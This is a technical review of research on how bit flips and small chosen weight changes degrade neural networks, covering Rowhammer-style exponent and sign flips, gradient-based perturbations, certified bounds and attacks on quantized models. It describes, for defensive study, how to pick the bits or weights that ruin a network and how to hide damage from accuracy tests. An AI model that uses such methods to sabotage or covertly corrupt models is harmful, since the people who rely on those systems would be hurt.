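Hong and colleagues compared networks with and without three features that might protect them: extra width, dropout and batch normalization. A wider network has more neurons in each layer and therefore more redundancy. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, using averages recorded during training. The table gives the share of vulnerable weights, with the effect of PReLU in the last row for comparison.

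| Change to the network | Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers twice as wide | MNIST | 50.24 | 49.97 |
| Layers twice as wide | CIFAR-10 | 46.68 | 46.84 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 50.24 | 49.35 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 46.84 | 40.54 |
| Dropout and batch normalization | MNIST | 50.24 | 50.97 |
| Dropout and batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 46.84 | 45.96 |
| PReLU in place of ReLU | MNIST | 50.24 | 99.18 |

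Doubling the width of the digit network left the share of vulnerable weights unchanged, but their number rose from 10,972 to 42,812. The extra neurons can't cancel an output of 10³⁷, and each adds weights that a fault might hit.

Hong and colleagues expected dropout and batch normalization to help, because both tend to keep weights small. The weights did become smaller, but that makes little difference when a flip multiplies them by 2¹²⁸. A weight ten times smaller still ends up at around 10³⁶. Batch normalization also doesn't bring the inflated value back to a normal range, because in a trained network it only subtracts one fixed number and divides by another.

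The type of network also mattered little. In four of the five ImageNet classifiers, 42% to 49% of the weights were vulnerable. The share was 41% in the fifth, InceptionV3, but that figure includes extra classifiers that are useful only during training. Without them, the share was 46.5%.

### How bad the worst flips are

Many of the vulnerable weights can do far more harm than the threshold requires. In LeNet-5, about 47% of the weights could cause a RAD above 0.1, and about 40% could cause a RAD above 0.5. The share fell as the threshold rose in all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Hong and colleagues examined in this way, and in two of the ImageNet classifiers. But it hardly fell in ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, where roughly half of the weights could cause a RAD above 0.8, so nearly every vulnerable weight in these three networks can ruin the network.

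Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the models have at least one weight where flipping a single bit can cause an accuracy loss of more than 90%, but in their introduction they write that all 19 do. The weaker claim is easy to believe. In a simulated Rowhammer attack on VGG16, for example, one flip produced a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 0.9992.

The stronger version is odd for the CIFAR-10 networks, because a RAD above 0.9 would require them to do worse than chance. They started at 80% to 91% accuracy, so falling to chance would give a RAD of only 0.88 or 0.89. Hong notes that the worst flips leave accuracy far below the roughly 10% of an untrained CIFAR-10 network. This could happen if the network's scores are NaN and the test counts them all as wrong, or if the damage makes the network favour wrong classes.

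### The risk from a random flip

The share of vulnerable weights gives a rough estimate of the danger from a fault that strikes at random. In the ImageNet version of VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable through their highest exponent bit. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so the probability that it does harm is

0.421 ÷ 32 = 0.0132

or 1.32%. Hong and colleagues call this a conservative estimate, because it assumes that none of the other 31 bits can do any harm. The full count for LeNet-5 gives a similar figure, with 28,902 harmful bits out of about 1.97 million, or 1.46%.

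If n flips are independent, the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − 0.0132)ⁿ. This gives 12% for 10 flips, just over 50% for 53, 73% for 100 and 99% for 350. An attacker who can't choose which bits to flip may therefore succeed by causing enough flips.

These figures seem to contradict an earlier result from Qin and colleagues, whose digit network still read 99.5% of digits correctly after about 5,300 random flips. If each flip had a 1.32% chance of doing harm, the chance that all 5,300 would be harmless would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. The main difference is that Qin and colleagues used a fixed-range format, which limited how far a flip could move a weight. They calculated that in float16, a single flip could turn a weight of about 0.33 into 21,840. Hong and colleagues distinguish the two studies by whether the errors were accidental or deliberate, but random flips would have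 wrecked a float32 network too.

### Choosing a few sign bits

Galil and colleagues tested sign flips in 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that a few flips can ruin a network if an attacker picks the right weights. Hong and colleagues had earlier concluded that sign flips could not do severe damage, because flipping the sign of a weight between −1 and 1 changes it by at most 2. Single sign flips were harmless in their digit networks, but they had not tested the sign bits of their larger networks.

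The basic method, Deep Neural Lesion, needs no images and does not run the network. It ranks the weights in the first ten layers by size, ignoring the sign, and flips the signs of the largest. In convolutional networks, it picks at most one weight from each kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a feature such as an edge.

The same approximation that LeCun and colleagues used for pruning explains the choice of large weights. Flipping the sign of a weight u moves it twice as far as deleting it would, so the predicted rise in the loss is ½h(2u)², or 2hu², where h is the curvature. That is four times the weight's saliency, which is the predicted rise from deleting it. If the curvature is similar for all the weights in a layer, the largest weights are the most damaging to flip.

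That condition often fails, since curvature depends on the inputs a weight receives. A second version of the method, 1P-DNL, therefore runs the network once on a random input and works backwards to find the gradient g of the summed outputs for each weight. It then ranks the weights by

|u| + |ug + ½u²g²|

where g² is a rough substitute for the curvature. Both rules rely on a formula that is accurate only for small changes, and reversing a large weight is not a small change. The theory explains why the rules are sensible guesses, but the case for them is the damage they do in tests.

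Galil and colleagues target early layers because every later layer computes from the corrupted output. The effect is clearest in ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are in its late layers. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network lowered its accuracy by only 0.13%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%.

The limit of one flip per kernel prevents flips from cancelling out. For example, a kernel that detects horizontal edges may have −1, −2, −1 in its top row, zeros in the middle and 1, 2, 1 at the bottom. In an area of uniform brightness 1, its output is the sum of its weights, which is 0. If one flip changes the 2 to −2, the sum becomes −4, and the kernel responds strongly to every plain bright area. If a second flip changes the −2 in the top row to 2, the sum returns to 0. The kernel is still a bad edge detector, but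 it no longer responds to uniform areas.

The same thing happened in a real network, MobileNetV3-Large. Two sign flips lowered its accuracy by 81%. Adding a third flip in a kernel that already had one reduced the drop to 47%, while adding it in a different kernel increased the drop to 94%.

The table shows how much accuracy six of the 48 classifiers lost, as a percentage of their original accuracy. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

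| Classifier | Basic method: 1 flip | 2 flips | 10 flips | 1P-DNL: 1 flip | 2 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 51.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| VGG16 | 13.0 | 53.8 | 88.9 | 13.0 | 53.8 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 17.2 | 84.9 | 99.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 27.0 |
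| EfficientNetV2-S | 3.5 | 7.7 | 90.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 12.8 |

With the basic method, a single sign flip caused a RAD above 0.1 in 27 of the 48 classifiers, so sign flips can do serious harm even though the change in the weight is small. After ten flips, 42 classifiers had lost more than 60% of their accuracy, according to the results for individual models, although Galil and colleagues report 43 in their summary.

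The best-known result, a 99.8% loss of accuracy in ResNet-50 after two flips, comes from 1P-DNL. The basic method caused only a 6.6% loss with two flips. Its result for eight flips is uncertain, because the paper gives 99.7% in a comparison with other attacks and 40.8% in the results for individual models.

Neither method works reliably on every network. EfficientNet-B7 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy after ten flips with either method, and the extra information that 1P-DNL uses made the attack on EfficientNetV2-S much weaker. Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of weights in a network and the damage it suffered.

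This is consistent with the finding that many classifiers survive 100,000 random sign flips. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so 100,000 random flips have about a 0.4% chance of including any particular weight.

The attack also worked on networks that locate objects in an image. Mask R-CNN draws a box around each object, traces its outline and labels it. Galil and colleagues flipped one sign bit in the part of the network that extracts features, and the score for its boxes fell from 0.38 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the damaged network still traced a dog's outline accurately but mislabeled the dog. The score for YOLOv8-seg, another network for the same task, fell slightly less, from 0.33 to 0.05.

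Galil and colleagues go further and argue that in image networks a sign flip usually does more damage than a flip of the highest exponent bit. Their evidence is thin. Ten sign flips did more damage than ten exponent flips in six of the 11 classifiers they tested, and less in the other five. In EfficientNet-B0 the accuracy loss was 96% for sign flips and 37% for exponent flips, but in ResNet-18 it was 71% for sign flips and 99.9% for exponent flips.

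The choice of weights may have favoured sign flips. If both tests used the largest weights, some could have had a magnitude of 2 or more. Such weights already have a 1 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping it shrinks them to almost zero, which does no more damage than pruning them. An attacker using exponent flips would do better to pick positive weights smaller than 1, and most networks have millions of those.

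## Why do tiny chosen changes do harm that random noise does not?

An exponent flip ruins a network by making one weight enormous. A network can also fail when every weight changes by an amount too small to matter on its own. As in the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, small errors mostly cancel if their signs are random but add up if their signs agree. The total can be far larger in a network with millions of weights, provided someone works out whether to increase or decrease each one.

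### Finding the worst small change

Sun and colleagues, who define a small change by the number of weights it affects and by its size ε, wanted to know how far such a change could raise the loss. If w is the list of weights and a the list of changes, they were looking for the largest value of

L(w + a) − L(w)

over all changes that alter at most n weights and have size exactly ε. Nobody can try every such change in a large network, so they approximated the rise in the loss with the gradient:

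L(w + a) − L(w) ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ

where k is the number of weights. The change that makes this sum largest depends on how one measures size.

If ε limits the change to any single weight, the best choice is to move the n weights with the steepest gradients by the full ε each, in the direction that raises the loss. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of those gradients' absolute values. If ε instead limits the straight-line length of the whole change, and every weight may move, the best choice is to move each weight in proportion to its gradient. The predicted rise is then εG, where G = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ²) is the length of the gradient.

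The network with three weights had gradients of −3, −0.75 and −0.25. With a limit of 0.01 on the change to each weight, the attack lowers all three by 0.01. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × (3 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.04, and the actual rise is 0.046. With a limit of 0.01 on the total length of the change, the attack lowers the weights by about 0.0097, 0.0024 and 0.0008, and the predicted rise is 0.031.

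The attack computes a single gradient over a set of examples and uses it to update the weights once, in the opposite direction to a training step.

### Tests on five tasks

Sun and colleagues compared these chosen changes with random ones of the same size. In the table, both versions move every weight by the stated amount, and only the signs of the changes differ. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. The parsing score is the percentage of words that the network links to the right word in the sentence.

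| Task and network | Undamaged | Chosen, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Chosen, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 (accuracy, %) | 72.5 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (accuracy, %) | 94.3 | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| German to English, transformer (BLEU) | 35.33 | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |
| Parsing, small network (%) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Word prediction, LSTM (log perplexity, lower is better) | 4.25 | no visible change | no visible change | 4.52 |

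The table omits random changes of 0.001 because they shifted all five scores by less than 0.1. On ImageNet, even chosen changes of 0.0001 lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by ten points.

A change of 0.001 is small compared with rounding, which moves some weights by up to 0.005 in the earlier example of an 8-bit layer with a step of 0.01. Yet 8-bit rounding lowered the accuracy of Rakin's ImageNet classifiers by less than half a percentage point.

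The ImageNet result may be somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. For the other four tasks, they computed it on the training data, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell by 58 points.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of language model, held up much better than the others. Chosen changes of 0.01 made the other four networks useless or nearly so, but raised the LSTM's perplexity only from about 70 to 92. At 0.1, chosen changes made it fail too, raising its perplexity to more than 500,000, compared with about 84 for random changes. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the LSTM was less sensitive, so it is hard to tell which other networks would be as well.

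When Sun and colleagues changed only ten weights at a time, the normalization layers were the most sensitive part of both ResNet-34 and the transformer. Each weight in these layers rescales a whole group of signals, so a small error there spreads widely. Convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at every position in the image, were more sensitive than fully connected layers, which use each weight once.

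### A random direction in millions of dimensions

A theorem by Sun and colleagues explains why random changes do so little. It uses the total length ε as the measure of size. In the worst case, the loss rises by about εG. For a random direction, the average rise is about

½ × ε² × (h₁₁ + h₂₂ + … + hₖₖ) ÷ k

or half of ε² times the average curvature. The gradient drops out of the average because every direction is as likely as its opposite, so slopes up and slopes down cancel. What remains is the curvature term, and it shrinks faster as the change gets smaller. Making ε ten times smaller divides the worst-case harm by ten and the average harm by 100.

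The theorem uses a geometric argument to rule out large rises and falls that cancel out to an average of nearly zero. Moving a distance ε in some direction changes the loss by about εG times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. The cosine is 1 for a move along the gradient and 0 for a move at right angles to it.

Turn the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them. The cosine is then simply the part of a direction of length 1 that lies along that axis. The squares of its k parts must add up to 1, and no axis is special to a random direction, so each square averages 1/k and a typical part has a size of about 1/√k. Ignoring the sign, the average cosine is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.5 in three and 0.025 in 1,000. ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights, which gives

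√(2/π) ÷ √22,000,000 ≈ 0.00017

A random change therefore has, on average, less than one five-thousandth of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient, and half the time it lowers the loss. Trying many random changes hardly helps, because the chance that a random direction's cosine with the gradient exceeds 0.001 in absolute value is about three in a million, and the chance that it exceeds 0.01 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰.

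In the table of results, the limit is on the change to each weight, not on the total length, but the same reasoning applies. If all 22 million gradients had the same size, changes with the right signs would all push the loss upwards. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel, typically leaving a net effect equal to that of about 4,700 of them.

Sun and colleagues checked the theorem by moving a language model's weights a distance of 0.0005 in each of 10,000 random directions. The loss changed by less than 0.00007 in 99.5% of the trials. For a move of the same distance along the gradient, the formula εG predicts a change of 0.044, more than 600 times as much. The random changes, though tiny, were nearly three times as large as the theorem predicted, perhaps because the prediction leaves out curvature.

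### How far the slope can be trusted

The argument uses the slope at the trained weights, so it is reliable only close to them. The theoretical figures for the random trials imply that the language model had about 23 million weights, which would fit the LSTM in the table. If they are the same network, changing every weight by 0.001 moved it almost 10,000 times as far as the random trials did, yet its log perplexity rose by less than 0.1. In that case, the loss must have stopped rising at its initial rate long before the weights had moved that far.

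Sun and colleagues also proved that their change is close to the worst possible one, but only if the loss curves smoothly upwards and ε is small enough. The guarantee's possible error grows with the number of weights and shrinks as the gradient gets longer, so for a large, well-trained network with a short gradient, the guarantee covers only minute changes. The measured damage doesn't depend on the proof. The worst possible change would do at least this much damage, and a more careful search might find one that does more.

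The factor of several thousand also applies only when random and chosen changes are the same small size. In four of the five tasks, random changes of 0.01 did about as much harm as chosen changes of 0.001, or somewhat less. The LSTM showed a similar pattern with random changes of 0.1 and chosen changes of 0.01. Random noise therefore had to be only about ten times as large, or a little more, to do comparable damage. This makes sense if the damage from noise grows with the square of its size or faster.

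A more basic objection is that training pushes the gradient towards zero. LeCun and colleagues assumed it had reached zero when they derived their pruning formula. If G were exactly zero, the worst-case rise of εG would also be zero, and only curvature could explain the damage.

Curvature is just as uneven. Near a minimum, we can describe the loss using a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. Moving a distance ε along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λε². A random direction is a mixture of them all, so its curvature is, on average, the mean of the eigenvalues. If a network with 28 million weights has ten directions of equally high curvature and is flat in all the others, moving along one of the ten raises the loss 2.8 million times as much as the average random move of the same length.

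Real networks roughly fit this picture. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) measured the curvature of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, and found that most eigenvalues were close to zero while a few were far larger than the rest. According to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), earlier experiments often found as many of these outliers as there were classes. But *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that the many tiny eigenvalues together make up a substantial share of the total. The average curvature would then be higher than in the example, and a chosen direction would have less advantage over a random one.

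*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which gradients lay largely along the sharp directions, those with outlying eigenvalues. An attacker who follows even a small gradient may therefore move in the directions where the loss rises most steeply, faster than the slope alone predicts. This probably helps explain why Sun's attack works so well on trained networks. It is also a reason to look for flatter regions during training, as *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) does.

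### The same contrast in larger models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares moving a model's weights in random directions with moving them in the worst direction that a gradient-based search could find. Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. In random directions, the scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. In the worst direction, all four scores collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

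The basins are wide. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score unchanged when the noise in each weight has a typical size of 0.01. Across the model's roughly 7.6 billion weights, this noise adds up to a straight-line distance of about 870.

The basin has a flat floor partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a model can become less sure of an answer without losing a point. When Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities that the models gave to the correct text, the surface was smooth. They also found that the basins were larger in larger models and hard to see in a model with half a billion weights. Tolerating more random noise evidently did not protect a model from changes in the worst direction.

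### Many tiny changes and one huge one

An exponent flip can do harm without other errors lining up with it, because the corrupted weight outweighs everything else in its neuron. An attacker also doesn't need the gradient to choose the weight, since about half of the weights in a typical float32 classifier will work.

Sun and colleagues tested some cases between these, changing only 100 of the weights in ResNet-34 and varying the size of the changes. The table shows the network's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 72.5% before the damage.

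| Change to each of 100 weights | Random weights (%) | Chosen weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no visible change | 67.5 |
| 1 | no visible change | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Changes of size 1 do harm only if the weights and signs are chosen deliberately, but changes of size 10 do harm whichever 100 weights are changed, at least in this network. The translation network behaved similarly. Changes of 1 to chosen weights reduced its BLEU score to zero, while the same changes to random weights barely affected it, and random changes of 10 lowered the score from 35 to 12. The LSTM was again the exception, as neither kind of change had a visible effect up to a size of 10.

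Changing every weight by 0.001 means altering some 22 million stored numbers, most of them in several bits, while an exponent flip alters one bit. These small changes are therefore poorly suited to an attack through faulty memory, but anyone who can replace the whole file of weights can make them.

### Proving that no small change does harm

Passing random trials is weak evidence that a network is safe, because such trials almost never find the worst direction. A certified bound is a proof that no change below a given size, in any direction, can alter the network's answer or raise its loss beyond some value.

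*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) limits the possible damage by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values that small weight changes can produce. In the network with three weights, suppose each weight may move by up to 0.01. The first layer's result then lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the output between 0.67 and 0.83. The right answer was 1, so the loss can't exceed about 0.109. The gradient-based attack reaches exactly that value, so no tighter bound is possible here. In deeper networks, the ranges tend to become too wide, because the calculation may combine extremes that no single set of weights could produce together.

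*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates the smallest weight change that would alter a network's answer. It starts from the margin, the gap between the score of the right class and the next highest score. Suppose the last layer receives 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and the margin is 3. Lowering each weight for the right class by 0.0015 and raising each weight for its rival by the same amount reduces the margin to zero. That change has a length of only 0.067, and no shorter change to the last layer can do the same. If the signs of those 2,000 changes were random, they would typically move the margin by only about 0.07.

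For earlier layers, Evans and Tanner derived an exact formula for the smallest change that alters the answer, which applies when one can trace a desired output back through the later layers. They tested it on a five-layer network that sorted points into four classes, where the predicted minimum ranged from 0.104 to 0.421, depending on the layer. When they searched for small changes by training one layer at a time, every change that altered the answer was larger than the predicted minimum. The closest was 0.110, against a minimum of 0.104. In a ten-layer network, a smaller total change could alter the answer when it was spread over more layers.

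They also give a more general bound for changes to the whole network. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the list of scores by at most K × d, then altering the answer takes a distance of at least

margin ÷ (√2 × K)

For one image and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, so the minimum distance is about 0.0032. Spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights, that is a change of about a millionth per weight. Evans and Tanner then pruned the network step by step, and its answer changed only after they had removed 17% of the weights, at a distance of 0.091, nearly 30 times the minimum. A gap like this is expected because pruning isn't aimed at the steepest direction.

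The result is described as a provable threshold, but its K is only an estimate, based on how fast the scores change at the current weights. A proof would need a value of K that holds everywhere within the threshold distance. The result also covers only one image, and other images may have smaller margins.

Chen and colleagues get a bound for billions of weights by changing what they make the promise about. They consider a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights each time someone uses it. Averaging over the noise smooths out the cliffs. If the noise in each weight has a typical size of σ and the model's average score is p, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after any change of length d the average score is at least

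Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the values in their example for Qwen2.5-7B, a change of length 0.003 can lower the score to no less than 0.61. The noise itself moves the model about 260 units, nearly 90,000 times as far. The guarantee is therefore sound but covers very little, and it doesn't apply to the ordinary model without noise.

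Better methods may narrow these gaps, but probably not for every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a network whose weights may each vary within a set range. It shows that a method for doing this would also solve a problem about systems of equations in real numbers that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. The analysis takes into account that a convolutional layer uses the same stored weight in many places, so an error in that weight appears in all of them.

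### Damage that accuracy misses

All the attacks so far raise the loss on ordinary inputs, so a simple accuracy test would reveal them. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for small weight changes that such a test would miss. They started with two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist images whose pixels have been altered very slightly to cause a mistake. They measured this resistance by adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a search for the most harmful alteration. The search could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

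Yu and colleagues first adjusted the weights to make the network worse on doctored images, then restored its accuracy on ordinary ones while keeping the new weakness. They used 500 images for this and changed each weight by at most a fixed percentage of its size. The table shows the results for a limit of 10%.

| Network | Change to the weights | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
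| ResNet-56 | None | 83 | 49 |
| ResNet-56 | Random | 81 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-56 | Chosen | 87 | 1 |
| VGG19 | None | 80 | 45 |
| VGG19 | Random | 78 | 34 |
| VGG19 | Chosen | 77 | 8 |

ResNet-56 lost almost all its resistance to doctored images while its ordinary accuracy rose by four points, giving a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of −0.05, which looks like an improvement. Ordinary accuracy may have risen because training a network to resist doctored images often lowers it, and the attack removes that resistance. With a limit of 2%, the attack did much less. VGG19's adversarial accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 39% after random changes.

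Yu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, such changes exist in networks that are wide or deep enough. Their proof for a network with one hidden layer shows how damage can stay hidden. Suppose an image has 3,072 equal values. Raising a neuron's weights for the first half of the image by 0.001 and lowering those for the second half by 0.001 leaves the neuron's sum for that image unchanged. But if the first half of the image then brightens by 8/255 and the second half darkens by as much, the changes to the weights and the image line up and add about 0.1 to the sum. If 1,000 neurons shift this way and each feeds into the scores with a weight of 0.1 and a suitable sign, the scores move by about 10, which is enough to change the answer.

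Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a single class. In another test on VGG19, again with a limit of 10%, Yu and colleagues reduced accuracy on one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to 1% while the other nine stayed at 80%. If the undamaged network was equally accurate on all ten classes, its overall accuracy fell from 80% to about 72%. That is a RAD of about 0.1, right at the threshold Hong and colleagues used for counting a weight as vulnerable.

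## Does storing weights as small integers remove the danger?

Quantization, which engineers mostly use to save memory and time, also rules out the most extreme change to a single weight, because an 8-bit integer can't hold the enormous numbers that let an exponent flip ruin a floating-point network. But an attacker who can choose a dozen or so bits to flip can still ruin a quantized classifier, and most quantized networks also contain some numbers that are not small integers.

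### What one flip can do to an integer

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight stored as 85. Flipping its top bit, which counts for −128, changes it to −43. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.85 to −0.43.

A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most those 128 steps, and the damaged weight is never much larger than the largest weight the layer had before. In the earlier example, the neuron's sum was usually around 3, and an exponent flip in a weight with an input of 0.5 added 2.7 × 10³⁷ to it. If that weight were stored in 8 bits with a scale of 0.01, a single flip could change the sum by at most 0.64.

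Hong and colleagues tested the idea on a version of LeNet-5, one of their digit-recognition networks, in which 49.0% of the float32 parameters were vulnerable. They converted the parameters in all layers to 8-bit integers, flipped each bit in turn and found no vulnerable parameters. The conversion lowered accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.03%. They also tried a binary version, in which nearly every weight is either −1 or 1. In that version, 623 parameters (1.0%) were vulnerable, including 150 in the first layer and 420 in the last. Vulnerable parameters were expected in the first layer because the binary method leaves it unconverted.

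The count of zero is not conclusive, because it covers only single flips in a small network and excludes flips that reduce accuracy by less than a tenth. Single sign flips were also harmless in the digit networks, yet Galil and colleagues later destroyed the accuracy of much larger ImageNet classifiers with one or two sign flips.

### Proofs about single flips

Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter test, a network fails if a flip changes its answer for even one chosen input. Their tool, BFAVerifier, checks every weight and every bias (a number that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the input). For each one, it calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that flips could produce. If that range is too wide to show whether a flip could change the answer, an exact solver looks for either a proof that none does or a flip that does.

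The results varied a lot between networks. On six small 8-bit digit-recognition networks with 20 images each, the tool proved 51 of the 120 cases safe from any single bit flip and found a harmful flip in the other 69. All 20 images were safe in a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, but none were in a network with five such layers. In two larger networks, with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, all 40 cases were safe.

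Zhang and colleagues also checked 8-bit networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In each check, they tested whether flipping up to one, two or four bits of a single parameter could break a safety rule that held for the undamaged network. The tool found such an attack in 133 of 165 checks and proved that none existed in 14, while the other 18 ran out of time. On average, at least 98% of the parameters were safe for every rule, but an attacker needs only one harmful parameter to break a rule.

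These failures are consistent with Hong's count of zero, because a flip that changes the answer for one digit may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. But they show that limiting how far a weight can move doesn't limit the effect on a particular answer, which may depend on a very small margin.

### Searching for a series of flips

Rakin and colleagues accepted that flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight usually does little, and looked for a short series of flips that together would destroy the network's accuracy. Their Bit-Flip Attack chooses the flips by progressive bit search, which requires full knowledge of the weights.

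The search starts by calculating how fast the loss would change with each stored bit. This is the gradient for the weight, multiplied by the scale factor and by the value of the bit's position, such as 64 or −128. Suppose the weight w₁ in the network with three weights is an 8-bit integer with a scale of 0.01, while the other two weights stay as they were. The integer is 16, stored as 00010000, and the gradient for the weight is −2.73. The gradient for its top bit is

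−2.73 × 0.01 × (−128) = 3.49

This gradient is positive and the bit is 0, so changing the bit to 1 should raise the loss. The next bit, worth 64, is also 0, but its gradient is −1.75, so changing it to 1 should lower the loss, which doesn't help an attacker.

As before, the gradient is unreliable for such large changes. Flipping the top bit changes the weight to −1.12, which makes the neuron's sum negative. ReLU turns the sum into 0, so the output is 0 and the loss rises by 0.95 instead of the predicted 3.49. The search therefore uses gradients only to pick the most promising bit in each layer. It flips that bit, measures the actual loss on a sample of images and flips the bit back. After trying every layer, it reapplies the flip that raised the loss most. It then recalculates the gradients for the damaged network and repeats the process.

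Rakin and colleagues used samples of 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. They didn't need the correct labels, because the search measures how much the damaged network's outputs differ from the undamaged network's.

A series of flips can succeed where one fails because their limited errors add up. In the example neuron, whose sum is usually around 3, one flip can change the sum by at most 0.64, but five flips in weights with similar inputs can change it by 3.2 if they all push the same way. A later flip can also cancel earlier ones, as the third sign flip did in MobileNetV3-Large, and recalculating the gradients after each flip helps to avoid this. The first flips also move the network away from the minimum where training left it, so the gradients that guide later choices are probably larger.

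The table shows how many flips the search needed to push four CIFAR-10 classifiers below 11% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Each entry gives the median of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The undamaged networks scored between 91.5% and 93.6%.

| Network | Flips with 8-bit weights | Flips with 6-bit weights | Flips with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
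| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

The ImageNet classifiers were no harder to ruin, although they have far more bits. The next table gives the median number of bit flips that pushed each one below 0.2% accuracy. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Network, 8-bit weights | Accuracy before (%) | Weight bits (millions) | Flips |
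|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.13 | 488.8 | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.50 | 93.5 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.13 | 174.4 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.84 | 204.5 | 11 |

Quantization makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. With float32 weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of one suitable weight is enough to destroy accuracy, and nearly half of the weights are suitable. With weights stored as small integers, the attacker has to find and flip around a dozen specific bits, which for ResNet-50 is about one bit in every 19 million.

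Rakin and colleagues suggest that so few bit flips are enough because an error in an early layer grows as later layers process it. To test this, they restricted the search to a single layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips lowered its accuracy to 10.06% when made in the first layer, but only to 84.61% when made in the last. In ResNets, however, the flips found by the search were spread fairly evenly across the layers, so the explanation may not apply to every design.

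### How often attacks use the top bit

Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, recorded which bits such attacks flip. They ran the Bit-Flip Attack and two other methods, which are designed to cause particular mistakes, 3,700 times on image classifiers with 8-bit weights. Of the 158,310 changes to weight values, 127,204 (80.4%) involved the top bit. Flipping one random bit in each weight would have made the share 12.5%. With 4-bit weights, the share was 71.4%, compared with 25% for random flips.

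This count shows which bits attackers use but doesn't measure how much harm each flip did. The preference for the top bit is partly built into the search, since the top bit's gradient is always twice as large as the next bit's. But flipping the top bit lowers a weight that is zero or positive and raises a negative one, so an attacker who wants to make a positive weight larger has to flip a lower bit. This may explain part of the remaining fifth.

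The count includes only attacks on the quantized weights themselves, so a defender can't conclude from it that protecting the top bit of every weight would be enough.

### The numbers that stay precise

Quantized networks usually keep a few parameters in more precise formats. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that bit flips in these parameters cause most of the damage. The parameters are mainly biases in convolutional networks and mainly the weights of normalization layers in language models.

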